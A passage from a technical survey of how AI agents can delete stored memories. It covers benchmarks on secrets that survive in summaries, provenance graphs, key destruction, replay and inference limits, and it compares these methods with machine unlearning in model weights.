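A pass means only that the text was missing from ten search results, which a system can achieve by hiding the record without deleting it. LETHE's own release command lowers a record's standing but keeps it in the log. MemPalace, which keeps everything word for word and offers no deletion, failed all 385 cases.

### Copies that outlive the source

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) examined what remains after a deletion succeeds. The researchers gave an agent a record containing an invented user's secret code and had the software build a summary of its records. They then deleted the source record, confirmed that it was gone and left the summary in place. They asked the agent for the code once, in plain words.

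They ran each case a second time with an agent that had never received the secret. It got a neutral message instead and went through the same summarising and deletion. For case *i*, let *E*ᵢ be 1 if the exposed agent gives the exact code and 0 if it doesn't, and let *C*ᵢ be the same for the agent that never saw it. The effect of the exposure is the average difference over all *N* cases:

effect = (1/*N*) × Σ(*E*ᵢ − *C*ᵢ)

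With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the counts were:

| How the records presented the secret | Exposed, then deleted | Never exposed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record stated it | 48 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 96 points |
| Several records restated it | 38 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 76 points |
| Related clues accompanied it | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 100 points |
| Separate records held its parts | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 points |
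| All cases | 136 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 68 points |

A second set of 200 cases, with unfamiliar names and wording, gave 128 recoveries against none.

The comparison with unexposed agents is essential when an agent could guess the secret. If the secret were whether Helen prefers a window or an aisle seat, an agent that knew nothing about her would be right about half the time. Suppose exposed agents were right in 136 of 200 cases and unexposed agents in 100 of 200. The deleted record would then account for only 36 correct answers, or 18 percentage points. An agent can't realistically guess a random code, so here all 68 points come from the exposure.

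Agents that kept only raw records revealed nothing after the deletion, so the leak came from the other agents' summaries. Recovering the deleted information didn't take skilled questioning either. The researchers also tried scripted and trained questioners that could ask up to ten questions, and 3,081 of the 3,088 recoveries across all these runs came on the first question.

The two-thirds figure measures how often a small, older model read the code back correctly, not how often real summaries preserve a secret. In this experiment, the software made a summary by joining the records word for word, so the summary always contained the code unless the secret had been split up from the start. A stronger model would probably read the code back more reliably, unless its developers had trained it to withhold such information.

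Disclosing a secret can also put it back into memory, because the conversation in which the agent reveals it is a new episode. Saleh and colleagues tested this with 76 Qwen agents that had already revealed their secret codes. In a fresh session, 64 of them revealed the code again when the software had saved nothing new, compared with all 76 when it had saved the recovered code. Saving made little difference for the other two models, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-medium, and sometimes slightly reduced later disclosure.

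The researchers tried to stop this with a filter that keeps a protected fingerprint of the deleted secret and rejects any new record containing exactly the same text. The filter blocked every attempt to save the code again. But Qwen agents still revealed the code in 147 of 200 cases, as many as without the filter, because the filter left the old summary untouched. It would also miss a paraphrase of Helen's message.

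### Disclosures that the scoring misses

An early version of *AfterDeleteBench* found no recovery with Mistral and Phi-3, but this result came from a mismatch in the answer format. The instructions told the model to put its answer inside a field called "final_prediction", while the scoring program checked one level higher and so counted answers that followed the instructions as missing.

Saleh and colleagues had not kept the replies from those runs, so nobody can check what the agents revealed. They repeated the comparison on new cases and kept the full text. When the instructions and the scoring program used different formats, the official score was again zero for both models, although Mistral's replies contained the secret in 77 of 104 cases and Phi-3's in 78. When the formats matched, the scores rose to 72% and 75%.

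The mismatch could reverse a finding. With the corrected format, saving the recovered code raised the number of Qwen agents that later disclosed it from 64 to all 76. With the mismatched format, the official count fell from 72 to 55 when the code was saved, so saving seemed to protect it, although all the agents' replies contained the code in both conditions.

A company could make the same mistake when testing its own deletion feature if it checks only the "answer" field of a reply and misses a secret in the explanation underneath. Auditors should at least search the complete reply. Even then, a search for "cardiology" would miss "the Wednesday visit was about Helen's heart", because it catches only exact wording.

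### Summaries protect secrets until someone deletes one

When Chen and colleagues planted code strings in chat histories, storing key facts instead of raw turns cut extraction by about 60% with both Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4o-mini. Their ICML 2026 abstract gives larger reductions, 76% and 64%. The 60% figure comes from the longer paper, which reports results from 500 conversations.

To measure what survives a deletion, they introduced a Forgetting Residue Score. They question the agent again afterwards and work out what share of the secrets it reveals from raw records and what share from summaries. The score is the larger of the two:

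residue = max(share revealed from raw records, share revealed from summaries)

If raw records reveal nothing and summaries reveal 21%, the score is 21%. An average would give 10.5% and make the store look safer than it is.

They tested several ways of deleting on 50 conversations. With Gemma, the residue was:

| What the software deletes | Store of raw turns | Store of key facts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 21% |
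| The secret in raw records only | 0% | 21% |
| The secret in raw records and summaries | 0% | 0% |

In the store of key facts, deleting the raw record had no measurable effect, because the agent was answering from the summaries, which the deletion did not change. GPT-4o-mini gave almost the same result, with a residue of 22%. Because there were only 50 conversations, the true figure for Gemma could plausibly be between 15% and 26%.

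Summarising therefore helps people who never delete anything, but it can leave people who do delete things worse off. Suppose users delete a share *p* of their secrets, and the software removes only raw records. A store of raw turns then exposes 79% × (1 − *p*) of all secrets, while a store of key facts exposes 21% whatever users delete. The two are equal when *p* is about 73%. Few users delete that much of what they would like to keep private, so the store of key facts exposes less overall. A store of raw turns would still have protected Helen better, because she asked for a deletion.

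A company can avoid this trade-off by including the summaries in the deletion. Chen and colleagues tested three ways to do this: rewriting the summaries from cleaned text, removing the secret from every layer, and replacing the secret with a redaction label. In the longer paper, all three brought the residue to zero. The conference abstract reports this result only for complete removal and redaction.

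These zeros apply to exact copies of random strings. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real requests concern facts people can paraphrase. A search for the original wording would not find a summary that calls Helen's appointment "a hospital visit", though the summary would still reveal much of what she wanted forgotten.

### Pieces of a secret and trails that lead to it

Agents can reconstruct a deleted secret even when no remaining record contains it in full. In another experiment, Saleh and colleagues used codes made of a region, a word and a number. They deleted the complete code everywhere but left its three labelled parts in separate records, along with the rule for joining them. The agents reconstructed the exact code in 62% to 82% of cases with Qwen, about 92% with Phi-3, and 86% to 99% with Mistral. Agents never exposed to the code reconstructed none.

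This seems to contradict the earlier result for secrets in separate parts, where Qwen recovered none of 50. The results probably differ because the later experiment labelled the parts and supplied the rule. When the researchers also removed the number, no agent could give the full code, but the agents still revealed the remaining parts. Mistral named the region and the word in all 104 cases of one set. A test that counts only the complete code as a disclosure would have given these agents a perfect score.

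The parts of the code came from the deleted secret, but other records can reveal a secret without coming from it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemCut* with 456 secrets in conversations that ran for one to three months. Each secret had a set of ordinary messages that together implied it but never stated it.

Suppose Helen's store still contains four messages about other matters after she has deleted the one about her appointment:

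- *A*: her taxi on Wednesday went to the Elm Street clinic.
- *B*: the Elm Street clinic treats only heart patients.
- *C*: she paid a bill from Dr Novak for a consultation that day.
- *D*: Dr Novak is a cardiologist.

Messages *A* and *B* together reveal the purpose of her visit, and so do *C* and *D*. To make the agent forget it, the software has to delete at least one message from each pair. Zhang and colleagues state the general rule with *X* for the set of deleted messages, *D* for those that state the secret, and *S* for any smallest combination that implies it:

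*D* ⊆ *X*, and *X* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅ for every *S*

To remove a secret, the software must delete every message that states it and at least one message from every combination that implies it. Secrets in *MemCut* had nearly 16 such combinations each on average, but deleting three of the implying messages was usually enough to break them all, and no secret needed more than five.

The researchers first deleted the messages that stated a secret, along with everything the software had made from them. They then measured how often a model could still work out the secret, using either what the agent's normal search found or every surviving record that was part of the trail. When given those surviving records directly, the four recent models tested could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets across five memory designs.

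In the next test, the software could delete ten more messages. It searched for 20 that seemed related to the user's request, and a language model chose which ten to remove. Although ten deletions were more than enough in principle, the model could still recover 39% to 76% of the secrets from the remaining records. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a plain store of raw turns, it recovered 44% from the records but only 10% through the normal search.

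An ordinary conversation with the agent would therefore make this deletion look much more successful than it was. The lower figure is more relevant to a colleague who can only ask the agent questions. The higher figure matters if the operator, a court or a hacker can read the store, though they would still have to find the relevant records among thousands.

The clean-up failed mainly because the search looked for messages that resembled the request. A search for a cardiology appointment will probably find "Dr Novak is a cardiologist" but may miss a related taxi receipt. In the plain store, the software did worst with secrets that linked different people or organisations, leaving 67% to 73% of them recoverable. Only 1% to 18% of secrets remained recoverable when the secret was a total calculated from several amounts, because removing any one amount prevents the calculation. Searching more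 widely for messages to delete helped more than deleting all of the first 20.

The researchers wrote these trails on purpose, so the percentages do not measure how many real secrets have them. A thorough deletion could also remove records Helen might need, such as the taxi receipt for an expense claim and the doctor's bill for her insurer. She would have to decide whether removing the inference was worth losing them, and the software could help by showing her the messages it proposed to delete.

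### Rebuilding what came from a deleted record

Saleh and colleagues tested a more reliable remedy for summaries that the software made from the deleted record. Whenever the software creates a summary, it saves a list of the source records it used, called the summary's provenance. When a user deletes a record, the software finds every summary that lists it as a source and replaces that summary with a new one built from the remaining sources.

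Suppose Helen's weekly summary lists five messages as its sources, and she deletes the one about her appointment. The software removes the summary and writes a new one from the other four. It does not need to recognise "cardiology" or "hospital visit" as sensitive, because it works from the list of sources rather than the wording. Her other plans for the week survive if they were in the other four messages.

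With this method, recovery fell to zero in every setting where deleting only the source had left a leak, both for complete codes and for codes split into parts. The agents also answered all 100 questions in a test of ordinary usefulness, but that test was easy because every answer was supported by a record the researchers had not deleted.

The result depends on a complete list of sources. Saleh and colleagues built the store themselves, recorded every source, and made summaries by joining text in a fixed order. A language model that writes a summary in its own words may draw on other memories in its prompt. If the software lists only that week's messages as sources and omits the older facts the model also read, it will not rebuild the summary when Helen deletes one of those facts. The planning habit is even harder to trace, because its source list may include only the summary and later trips,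 not her March message.

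## How to delete everything derived from an episode

To remove what the travel agent derived from Helen's March message, the software has to find those records or make them unreadable without finding them. The usual way to find them is a provenance graph, in which an arrow runs from one record to another if the program used the first to write the second. With complete links, this part of Helen's store looks like this:

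```
March message        ->  heart-patient note
March message        ->  weekly summary
Heart-patient note   ->  weekly summary
Four other messages  ->  weekly summary
Weekly summary       ->  planning habit
Two other trips      ->  planning habit
Planning habit       ->  Oslo offer
May request          ->  Oslo offer
```

The Oslo offer is the reply in which the agent listed only refundable fares. The software deletes each text along with its embedding.

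### Following the arrows

When Helen asks for the March message to go, the software can proceed as follows:

1. Find the March message.
2. Follow every arrow that leaves it, then every arrow that leaves the records it reaches, until no new records appear. This finds the note, the summary, the habit and the offer.
3. Stop the agent from using any of these five records.
4. Delete the message and whatever cannot or need not exist without it. The note has no other source, and nobody needs a new version of an old offer.
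5. Rebuild the rest in the order of the arrows: the summary from the four other messages, then the habit from the new summary and the two other trips.
6. Delete the old versions and let the agent use the new ones.

The program has to rebuild the summary before the habit, or it would write the habit from the old summary and bring the hospital visit back in. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) therefore withdraws all affected records before repairing any.

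If Helen accepts the Oslo offer and the agent updates the habit as a result, an arrow from the offer back to the habit would create a loop. Treating the updated habit as a new version with its own sources avoids this.

Rebuilding also helps with the legal question of whether Helen can have the planning habit erased. If the rebuilt habit still recommends refundable fares but no longer recommends keeping the day before a flight free, the missing recommendation probably came from her message. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a language model may write different text each time. *MemShift* (2026) points out that an advantage of older software that rebuilds outdated results is that the same inputs always give the same output.

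Rebuilding costs computing time, and some records may not be worth it. Zhao and colleagues choose the set of repairs that maximises

total value − *λ* × total cost

where *λ* sets how much cost matters. A record can be in the set only if every affected record it needs is in the set too. Suppose *λ* is 0.3, the summary has a value of 2 and a cost of 8, and the habit has a value of 5 and a cost of 4. The summary scores 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, so by itself it isn't worth rebuilding. The habit scores 5 − 1.2 = 3.8. Since the habit needs the summary, the software rebuilds both, for a total of 3.4.

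Most derived records could not be repaired after a deletion in tests. On records of tool use, the method restored 22.4% of the records it considered for repair, while trying every possible repair would have restored 24.6%. On longer memory histories, it restored only 5.1%, because most of the affected records depended on the deleted one as an input.

Six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM, left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected records in use after a source was deleted, was corrected or went out of date. With *MEMOREPAIR* the figure was zero, because the researchers supplied a complete graph and the software withdrew everything the graph reached. The test did not show whether a real agent's graph would be complete.

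### Where links go missing

The safest way to avoid missing links is to list everything in the model's prompt as a source, since nobody can tell from the outside which parts the model used. A program can do this without access to the model's inner workings, but it has to see the whole prompt, so it would miss any memory files that a tool reads by another route.

Older stores may have no links to follow. Ding and colleagues note that lossy summarising destroys the history that a deletion would need to trace. If the travel company starts to record sources in June, it still won't know what went into the summary from March. It could delete every summary from before June and rebuild them from the raw messages it still has, or admit that it cannot trace their sources.

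Users can also copy derived information into new records. Suppose the agent shows Helen her weekly summary, and she pastes it into a new chat to plan another trip. The software stores the pasted text as a new source record, with no arrow from the March message. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) notes more generally that some user actions create dependencies that the organisation holding the data cannot track, and so cannot properly delete.

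A search for similar wording would catch the pasted summary, though it can miss indirect clues. A careful system would therefore use the graph to find what the agent wrote and a search to find what Helen wrote.

### DeLLM

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) built DeLLM, a system that applies these ideas to conversations. Ohrimenko observes that DeChant proposes that users should be able to delete memories but does not discuss provenance or offer a technical way to carry out the deletion.

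The paper begins with chatbots that appeared to forget. Ohrimenko asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, but it brought the fact up in the next exchange. Copilot said it would not retain a fact, and the fact disappeared from its "Saved memories", but Copilot then referred to it because it was still in the chat history. In Gemini, deleting the prompts that mentioned Paris left replies that could still be used to work out where the user lived. These single examples do not show how often this happens. The companies acknowledged Ohrimenko's reports.

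Many chatbots include the most recent messages in every prompt, which makes precise deletion almost impossible. If each reply depends on the previous one, deleting a message means deleting every reply after it. Limiting the prompt to the last few messages does not help. In one example, the prompt contained only the last five messages, but the model could still reveal the user's location after the original statement was no longer in the prompt, because an intermediate reply had included the information.

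DeLLM instead starts each reply in a fresh session. It searches all past messages and adds at most five to the prompt, choosing those closest in meaning to the user's request and leaving out any with a similarity below 0.25. It then draws an arrow from the request and from each of these messages to the reply. If *m* is a message, everything that depends on it is

Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m*′) for every reply *m*′ that had *m* in its prompt

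Suppose a user and a model take turns writing eight messages, starting with the user. In message 1, the user writes "I live in Paris", and the software includes that message in the prompts for replies 2, 4 and 8. Deleting message 1 also removes those three replies. Reply 6 stays because the model wrote it from message 5 alone.

Ohrimenko tested this with two small OpenAI models on invented authors and on personal facts about invented users. A system that forgets well should do badly on questions about the deleted facts and well on questions about the others. These are the shares of correct answers with GPT-5-nano:

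| Facts | System | Deleted facts, before and after | Kept facts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors | Whole conversation in the prompt | 89% → 95% | 74.1% → 74.2% |
| Invented authors | DeLLM | 92.5% → 37.5% | 76.3% → 85.3% |
| Personal facts | Whole conversation in the prompt | 100% → 98.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Personal facts | DeLLM | 100% → 2.5% | 99.7% → 100% |

A model with no memory got 35% of the same questions right by guessing, so the 37.5% is little evidence that forgetting failed. The ordinary system did better on the author questions after the request to forget, probably because the request repeated the fact and moved it closer to the question.

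Deleting messages by similarity alone worked less well. In a test with 20 users, a loose similarity threshold reduced correct answers about deleted facts to 9%, but it also reduced correct answers about other facts from 100% to 86%. Matching DeLLM's deletion rate required a threshold so loose that only 25.8% of answers about other facts were still correct.

DeLLM's short prompts reduce its accuracy. On questions about long conversations between people, it answered 69% correctly with GPT-5-nano, compared with 76% when the model was given everything. Deletion was also easier in the tests than it would be for Helen, because each request specified which message to remove. DeLLM did not have to handle summaries, though Ohrimenko suggests treating them as derived messages and rebuilding them from their remaining sources.

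### Making derived records unreadable

Even a complete graph tells the software only which records to delete, not how to reach leftovers on a disk or in a backup. Ameur and colleagues designed LinEra to close this gap by destroying keys. Unlike a scheme with a separate key for each record, LinEra makes the key to the summary depend on the keys to all its sources:

*key of a derived record* = *H*(*keys of all its sources*, *its own secret value*)

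Here *H* is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody can compute the key to the heart-patient note or the weekly summary without the key to the March message, or the key to the planning habit without the key to the summary. Destroying one key therefore makes every later record in the chain unreadable, including copies that the software has no record of. Each derived record also has its own secret value, so Helen can erase the note and what the agent wrote from it while keeping her message.

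A company that stored one master key could always recompute a destroyed key, so LinEra arranges the keys to the source records in a tree. With eight source records, numbered 0 to 7, a master seed produces one seed for records 0–3 and another for records 4–7. Each of these produces two seeds, one for each pair of records, and each pair's seed produces the two individual keys.

To forget record 2, the software keeps only the seed for records 4–7, the seed for records 0–1, and the key to record 3. It destroys the master seed and every other seed that leads to record 2. From what is left, it can compute all eight keys except the one to record 2. The real tree has 32 levels, so each deletion adds at most 32 seeds of 40 bytes, or about 1.3 kilobytes. With a million records and short chains, a typical deletion took 9 milliseconds.

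Ameur and colleagues tested the scheme with the 35 secrets they had planted in conversations, then repeated the test with 71 secrets and a larger model. Each time, they deleted the messages containing the secrets, then gave an attacker every file and the current keys. The attacker looked for readable text, leftovers in the raw files, revealing embeddings, and derived records that mentioned the topic.

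| Method | Secrets recovered, small model (35 planted) | Secrets recovered, larger model (71 planted) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 70 |
| One key per record | 22 | 67 |
| LinEra, with only the three closest items in the prompt as sources | 3 | 13 |
| LinEra, with everything in the prompt as a source | 0 | 0 |

"Recovered" includes cases where only the topic was still readable. The third row shows the effect of incomplete links. LinEra destroyed the right keys, but the program had not listed the secret message as a source for some summaries.

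The researchers also proved that the full version is secure under standard assumptions about the encryption. The proof does not cover information that another message repeats, or copies that left the system earlier. LinEra also leaves the arrows unencrypted, so the attacker can see that a record existed and how many descendants it had.

### The cost of wide summaries

LinEra reached zero, but it erased 526 records in total to forget 35 messages. If Helen deletes a message, any summary the model wrote with that message in its prompt becomes unreadable, even if the message left no trace in the summary.

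Suppose users delete a random share *p* of all turns, and a summary draws on *k* of them. Each turn survives with probability 1 − *p*, and the summary survives only if all *k* do:

probability of losing the summary = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If users delete 1% of turns, a summary of 10 turns has a 9.6% chance of becoming unreadable. For a summary of 137 turns, the chance is about 75%.

Ameur and colleagues give this formula and found that forgetting a random 1% of turns erased 74.8% of the derived memories. The figure of 137 is only an illustration that happens to match their result. Their memories drew on an average of 167 turns, for which the formula gives 81%. The actual loss was lower because the number of turns varied between memories. If half the memories drew on 10 turns and half on 324, the average would also be 167, but the expected loss would be only 53%, because most of the memories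 that drew on 10 turns would survive.

The turn counts are so large because the model read earlier summaries when it wrote new ones, and the sources of the earlier summaries also counted as sources of the new ones. Forgetting a single turn erased an average of 58 of the 967 derived memories, about 6%.

Writing memories from small pieces of conversation avoids most of this loss. With the larger model, the researchers compared summaries of whole sessions with facts extracted from four turns at a time, without using older memories. They scored the overlap between the agent's answers and the correct ones from 0 to 100.

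| How the model writes memories | Average turns behind each memory | Memories lost when 1% of turns go | Answer score before deletion | After deletion | After rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From whole sessions | 181.5 | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| From four turns | 3.8 | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 |

Rebuilding restored the answers in both cases, but it took much more work for the wide summaries. The software had to summarise 169 sessions again, which took 19 minutes on one powerful graphics processor.

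The narrow method gave better answers even before any deletion, so on this evidence a company would lose little by adopting it. But short extracts copy secrets more faithfully. In a smaller test where each record had its own key, all 11 planted secrets survived in memories written from two turns at a time, compared with seven in memories of whole sessions. A company that deletes only the source messages would therefore be worse off with narrow memories than with memories of whole sessions.

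Existing software may need changes to benefit from LinEra. Mem0 shows its model the last ten messages whenever it extracts a fact. When the researchers added LinEra to Mem0 and deleted two of six messages, only one of 11 memories survived. In a run with 60 messages, three of 130 survived.

### Running the agent again without the message

Besides its memory store, an agent in the middle of a task has a conversation in progress, plans for the next steps, and usually a cache of intermediate calculations that saves the model from processing the same text again. Deleting a stored record does not change any of these.

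Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, set a demanding standard for such cases: the agent must behave as if it had never seen the deleted information. Let *R* be the agent's state and *o* what it observes at each step. Then

*R*ₜ = *F*(*R*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

where *F* is the combined effect of the model and the software around it. If the unwanted information arrived at step *τ*, everything before that step is the same as it would have been without it. The software can therefore go back to the state at step *τ* − 1, remove the information from the input, and run the later steps again. In a session of *T* steps, this means repeating

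*T* − *τ* + 1

steps. If Helen mentioned her appointment at step 31 of a 40-step session, the software repeats 10 steps instead of all 40. If she mentioned it at step 2, it repeats 39. Yao and colleagues prove that no exact method can manage with fewer in the worst case, unless it can trace which parts of its state the model actually used.

The experiments, on three small open models, show that partial measures are not enough. With Llama 3.1 8B, deleting only the memory record did not change how often the agent revealed the information, which it still did in 86% to 100% of episodes. When the researchers told the agent to forget and then asked in six different ways, it revealed the information every time, though the instruction had seemed to help when they asked a single question.

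They also tested whether a deleted message could affect an agent's choice without the agent mentioning it. The agent had to choose between two nearly equivalent providers after the user had ruled one out and then withdrawn the objection. Agents that had never seen the objection avoided that provider 32% of the time. Agents that had seen it, then lost the original message but kept their own summaries, avoided the provider 80% of the time and never mentioned why. After replay, the rate returned to 32%.

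On average, replay reprocessed 133 tokens, while a complete restart reprocessed 1,235, about nine times as many. A restart that reused the cache for the unchanged beginning reprocessed only 202, so most of the reduction comes from ordinary caching. The rest requires knowing which later steps don't depend on the deleted information. In these tests, half of the later steps didn't depend on it, and the software could identify them. If every later step depends on the deleted information, replay reprocesses as many tokens as a restart with caching.

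Subtracting the information from the agent's current state would be quicker than repeating steps, but is hard to do exactly. *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (2026) examines models that condense what they have read into a running set of numbers. A diagnosis changes those numbers when the model reads it and also changes how the model processes later messages, so removing only the original change leaves the later effects in place.

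Replay assumes that the later inputs would have been the same without the deleted episode. Suppose Helen mentions her appointment, the agent asks which clinic, and she answers "Elm Street". A replay without her first message still includes her answer, even though the agent would never have asked the question. The replay would also include the appointment itself if she had repeated it in another message. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) found that rebuilding an assistant's memory has the same limit, because the software reads any later message that repeats the content unless the deletion request covers that message too.

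### Limiting what the remaining records reveal

Someone may be able to infer deleted information from records that have no link to it. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that deletes one employee's salary band. Two other employees with the same team, job title, level, manager and city are both in band B4, so anyone who can read the table can guess the missing value.

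The company could also delete the employee's team and title, but the gaps may reveal something about the salary. Suppose team and title predict salary only in the higher bands, and the software deletes them only for employees in those bands. Anyone who sees the gaps then learns that the salary was high. Helen would have a similar problem if the software removed her taxi receipt and her doctor's bill along with the message, leaving one Wednesday in March noticeably empty.

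Chakraborty and colleagues propose a guarantee that limits how far the remaining records, and whatever the deletion itself reveals, can change an observer's prior opinion about the deleted information. A natural reference point is what someone could already have inferred before the user stored the information.

For example, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5% chance that Helen sees a cardiologist, which is odds of 1 to 19. If the rule is that the remaining records may at most double those odds, they can rise to 2 to 19, or a chance of about 9.5%. If a taxi receipt and a bill raise the outsider's estimate to 60%, the deletion breaks the rule, and the software has to remove or alter one of them. The rule limits only what the outsider can learn from the records, because deleting them can't undo what Helen has already told her colleagues.

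To enforce such a limit, the software needs a list of the relationships that connect remaining records to the deleted one. Total leakage is then at most

leakage through listed relationships + leakage through unlisted ones

The software can control only what is on the list. Existing methods also tend to treat each relationship as either certain or absent, but some are uncertain. A taxi to a clinic is a weak clue, because Helen might have been visiting a friend. Several weak clues can add up, and new records can strengthen old clues, so a guarantee that held in May may fail in September.

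*Amnesia by Design, Memory By Necessity* (2026) uses mutual information to express a similar goal. Mutual information measures how much the remaining state reveals about the deleted data, and it is zero only if the two are independent. In practice, researchers estimate it from how much better than chance the best available attacker can guess about the deleted data, so a better attacker might later show that the estimate was too low.

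These proposals set out what a good deletion should achieve. Chakraborty and colleagues propose a research agenda but report no experiments, and their example is a structured table of employees. Nobody has yet shown that a company could list the relevant relationships across years of free-text conversation.

### What each method has to trust

| Method | What it depends on | What it does not reach |
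|---|---|---|
| Delete along a provenance graph | Complete links, and software that really deletes what it finds | Backups, leftovers on disk, copies elsewhere |
| Destroy a key | Complete links, and no surviving copy of the old keys | Copies that someone has already decrypted |
| Replay without the message | A full log of inputs, and later inputs that would have been the same | Actions outside the program |
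| Limit inference | A list of the relationships that could reveal the information | Relationships that nobody listed |

For Helen's travel agent, the first two methods work best together. The software uses the graph to find what to rebuild, and destroying the key protects her even if the company fails to wipe an old disk. Both methods depend on links that the program has to record when it writes each memory, so a company can't wait for the first deletion request to start recording them. Replay is more useful for a session still in progress, such as when a security tool discovers that the agent has read a malicious web page.

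A company could check its links by planting harmless codes in test accounts, deleting the messages that contain them, and searching for the codes in everything that remains. This test can reveal a missing link but cannot prove that none are missing.

### Backups, other agents and actions already taken

If the company restores a backup, it has to repeat every deletion made since the backup was taken. It can do this from a list of record numbers, without keeping any of the deleted text. With LinEra, a restored backup contains only unreadable copies of the deleted records, as long as the company did not also back up the old keys. Ameur and colleagues suggest keeping the keys in a separate hardware device.

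The same researchers also tested what an unmodified copy of mem0 leaves behind. After they deleted every memory on the targeted topics, no live memory mentioned any of the three secrets, but all three were still in the program's files.

Caches need separate treatment. The travel company can clear its own, but the provider that runs the language model may hold another, which the company's provenance graph does not cover. When Yao and colleagues removed only the deleted text from a cache, the agent still revealed the information in up to 93% of episodes, because the model had calculated the surrounding entries while reading that text.

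Other agents may also hold copies. Suppose the travel agent told a hotel's agent that Helen has a heart condition and would like a room near the lift. The travel company can see in its graph that it sent this message, and it can pass on Helen's deletion request. It cannot delete the hotel's record or destroy a key that the hotel controls. Ding and colleagues describe new protocols for moving memories between agents from different suppliers. Some include a record of each memory's origin, which would help the hotel find the right entry, but the hotel would still have to delete it.

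If several agents share a store, the graph has to cover all of them. One agent may write a summary, another may use it to plan, and the plan may come back to the first agent as new information. The graph needs a link for each hand-over, or the deletion stops at the first agent.

Deleting a memory does not undo actions the agent has already taken because of it. By the time Helen deletes her message, the agent has moved her Lisbon flight and bought a more expensive ticket to Oslo. If she wants the money back, someone has to request a refund, which is a new action with its own record.

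Replay can make matters worse by repeating actions that have already taken effect. Ding and colleagues report research in which an agent restored to an earlier state words its requests slightly differently, so an outside service treats them as new and carries them out again. Helen could end up with two tickets to Oslo. Yao and colleagues avoid this by simulating such actions during replay and matching them to the originals. Their guarantee of exact forgetting does not cover actions that have already taken effect.

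The same limit applies to passwords. If Helen had typed her airline password into the chat, anyone who had copied it could still log in after every record of it was deleted. She would have to change the password.

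## How erasing a stored episode differs from machine unlearning

Provenance graphs, key destruction and replay remove information from an agent's records or its current session, but they don't change the language model's weights. If the travel company trained its model on Helen's March message before she deleted it, the company would need machine unlearning to remove the message's influence from the model.

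### Two standards for forgetting

Researchers define successful unlearning by comparison with a model that never saw the data. Let *D* be the training data, *F* the part to forget, *A* the training procedure and *U* the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if

*U*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *F*) has the same distribution as *A*(*D* ∖ *F*)

where *D* ∖ *F* means everything in *D* except *F*. The definition compares distributions because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. Retraining from scratch without *F* meets this standard automatically. For a large model, though, it is expensive and, as Staufer notes, requires access to all the data.

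Approximate unlearning aims for a model that behaves much like one retrained only on the data to keep, usually without a guarantee. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) measures success with a statistical test that compares these two models. Finding no clear difference counts as success, but an insensitive test could miss a real one.

Certified removal offers a guarantee between the two. The probability of any outcome after unlearning can be at most *e*^*ε* times its probability after retraining, plus a small allowance *δ*, and the same limit applies in reverse. With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0, neither probability can exceed the other by more than about 10.5%. According to *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), one well-known version requires a training problem with a simple bowl-like shape, which large language models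 don't have. It also requires engineers to add secret random noise during the original training and limit the total number of deletions. The guarantee covers only the model after removal, so someone who had also queried the earlier model could learn something from the difference.

Deletion from a memory store has a similar aim but a different object. If *B*(*H*) is the store that the software builds from a history *H*, deleting an episode *e* should leave

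*B*(*H* ∖ {*e*})

while the language model stays the same. Saleh and colleagues tested for this when they compared agents that had lost a secret with agents that never had it. A company can often produce the store it is aiming for, by rebuilding a few summaries from the remaining messages. To produce the corresponding model, it would have to repeat the training.

Neither standard requires the removal of the same fact from data that nobody asked to delete.

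The difference can be hard to see because researchers use the word "unlearning" for both. Xie and colleagues use "memory unlearning" for requests to forget something in an agent's store, although their test never changes the model's weights. Other researchers use "agent unlearning" or "agentic unlearning" for removing information from both the weights and the store. DeChant points out that existing unlearning techniques do not directly apply to episodic memories, which an agent collects after training. Those techniques would become relevant if a future design spread the memories through the model.

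### Retraining on partitioned data

Engineers can reduce the computation needed for exact unlearning by dividing the training data in advance and training a separate model on each part. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to work from 2021. When someone asks for data to be deleted, engineers retrain only the models whose parts contained it. With ten equal parts, removing one message takes about a tenth of the computation of a full retraining.

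The saving shrinks if one person's data are scattered. Suppose the travel company trained on 12 of Helen's conversations and assigned each to one of ten parts at random. Removing all 12 would affect an average of

10 × (1 − 0.9¹²) ≈ 7.2 parts

If the company had put all of a customer's conversations in the training data of just one of its models, it would have to retrain only that model to remove them. It would have to make this choice before training, and each model would learn from less data.

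### Adjusting the weights

Most work on large language models instead changes the finished weights. Training normally lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the right text. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the data to forget. By itself this can ruin the model, so a method called gradient difference also trains on data to keep. It minimises

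−(loss on data to forget) + (loss on data to keep)

A variant called KL minimisation replaces the second term with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the data to keep. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the unwanted answers as examples of bad output. Other methods disturb the model's internal representation of the material, or subtract the weight changes produced by learning it. Output filters can also stop a model from repeating something, but they leave the information in the weights.

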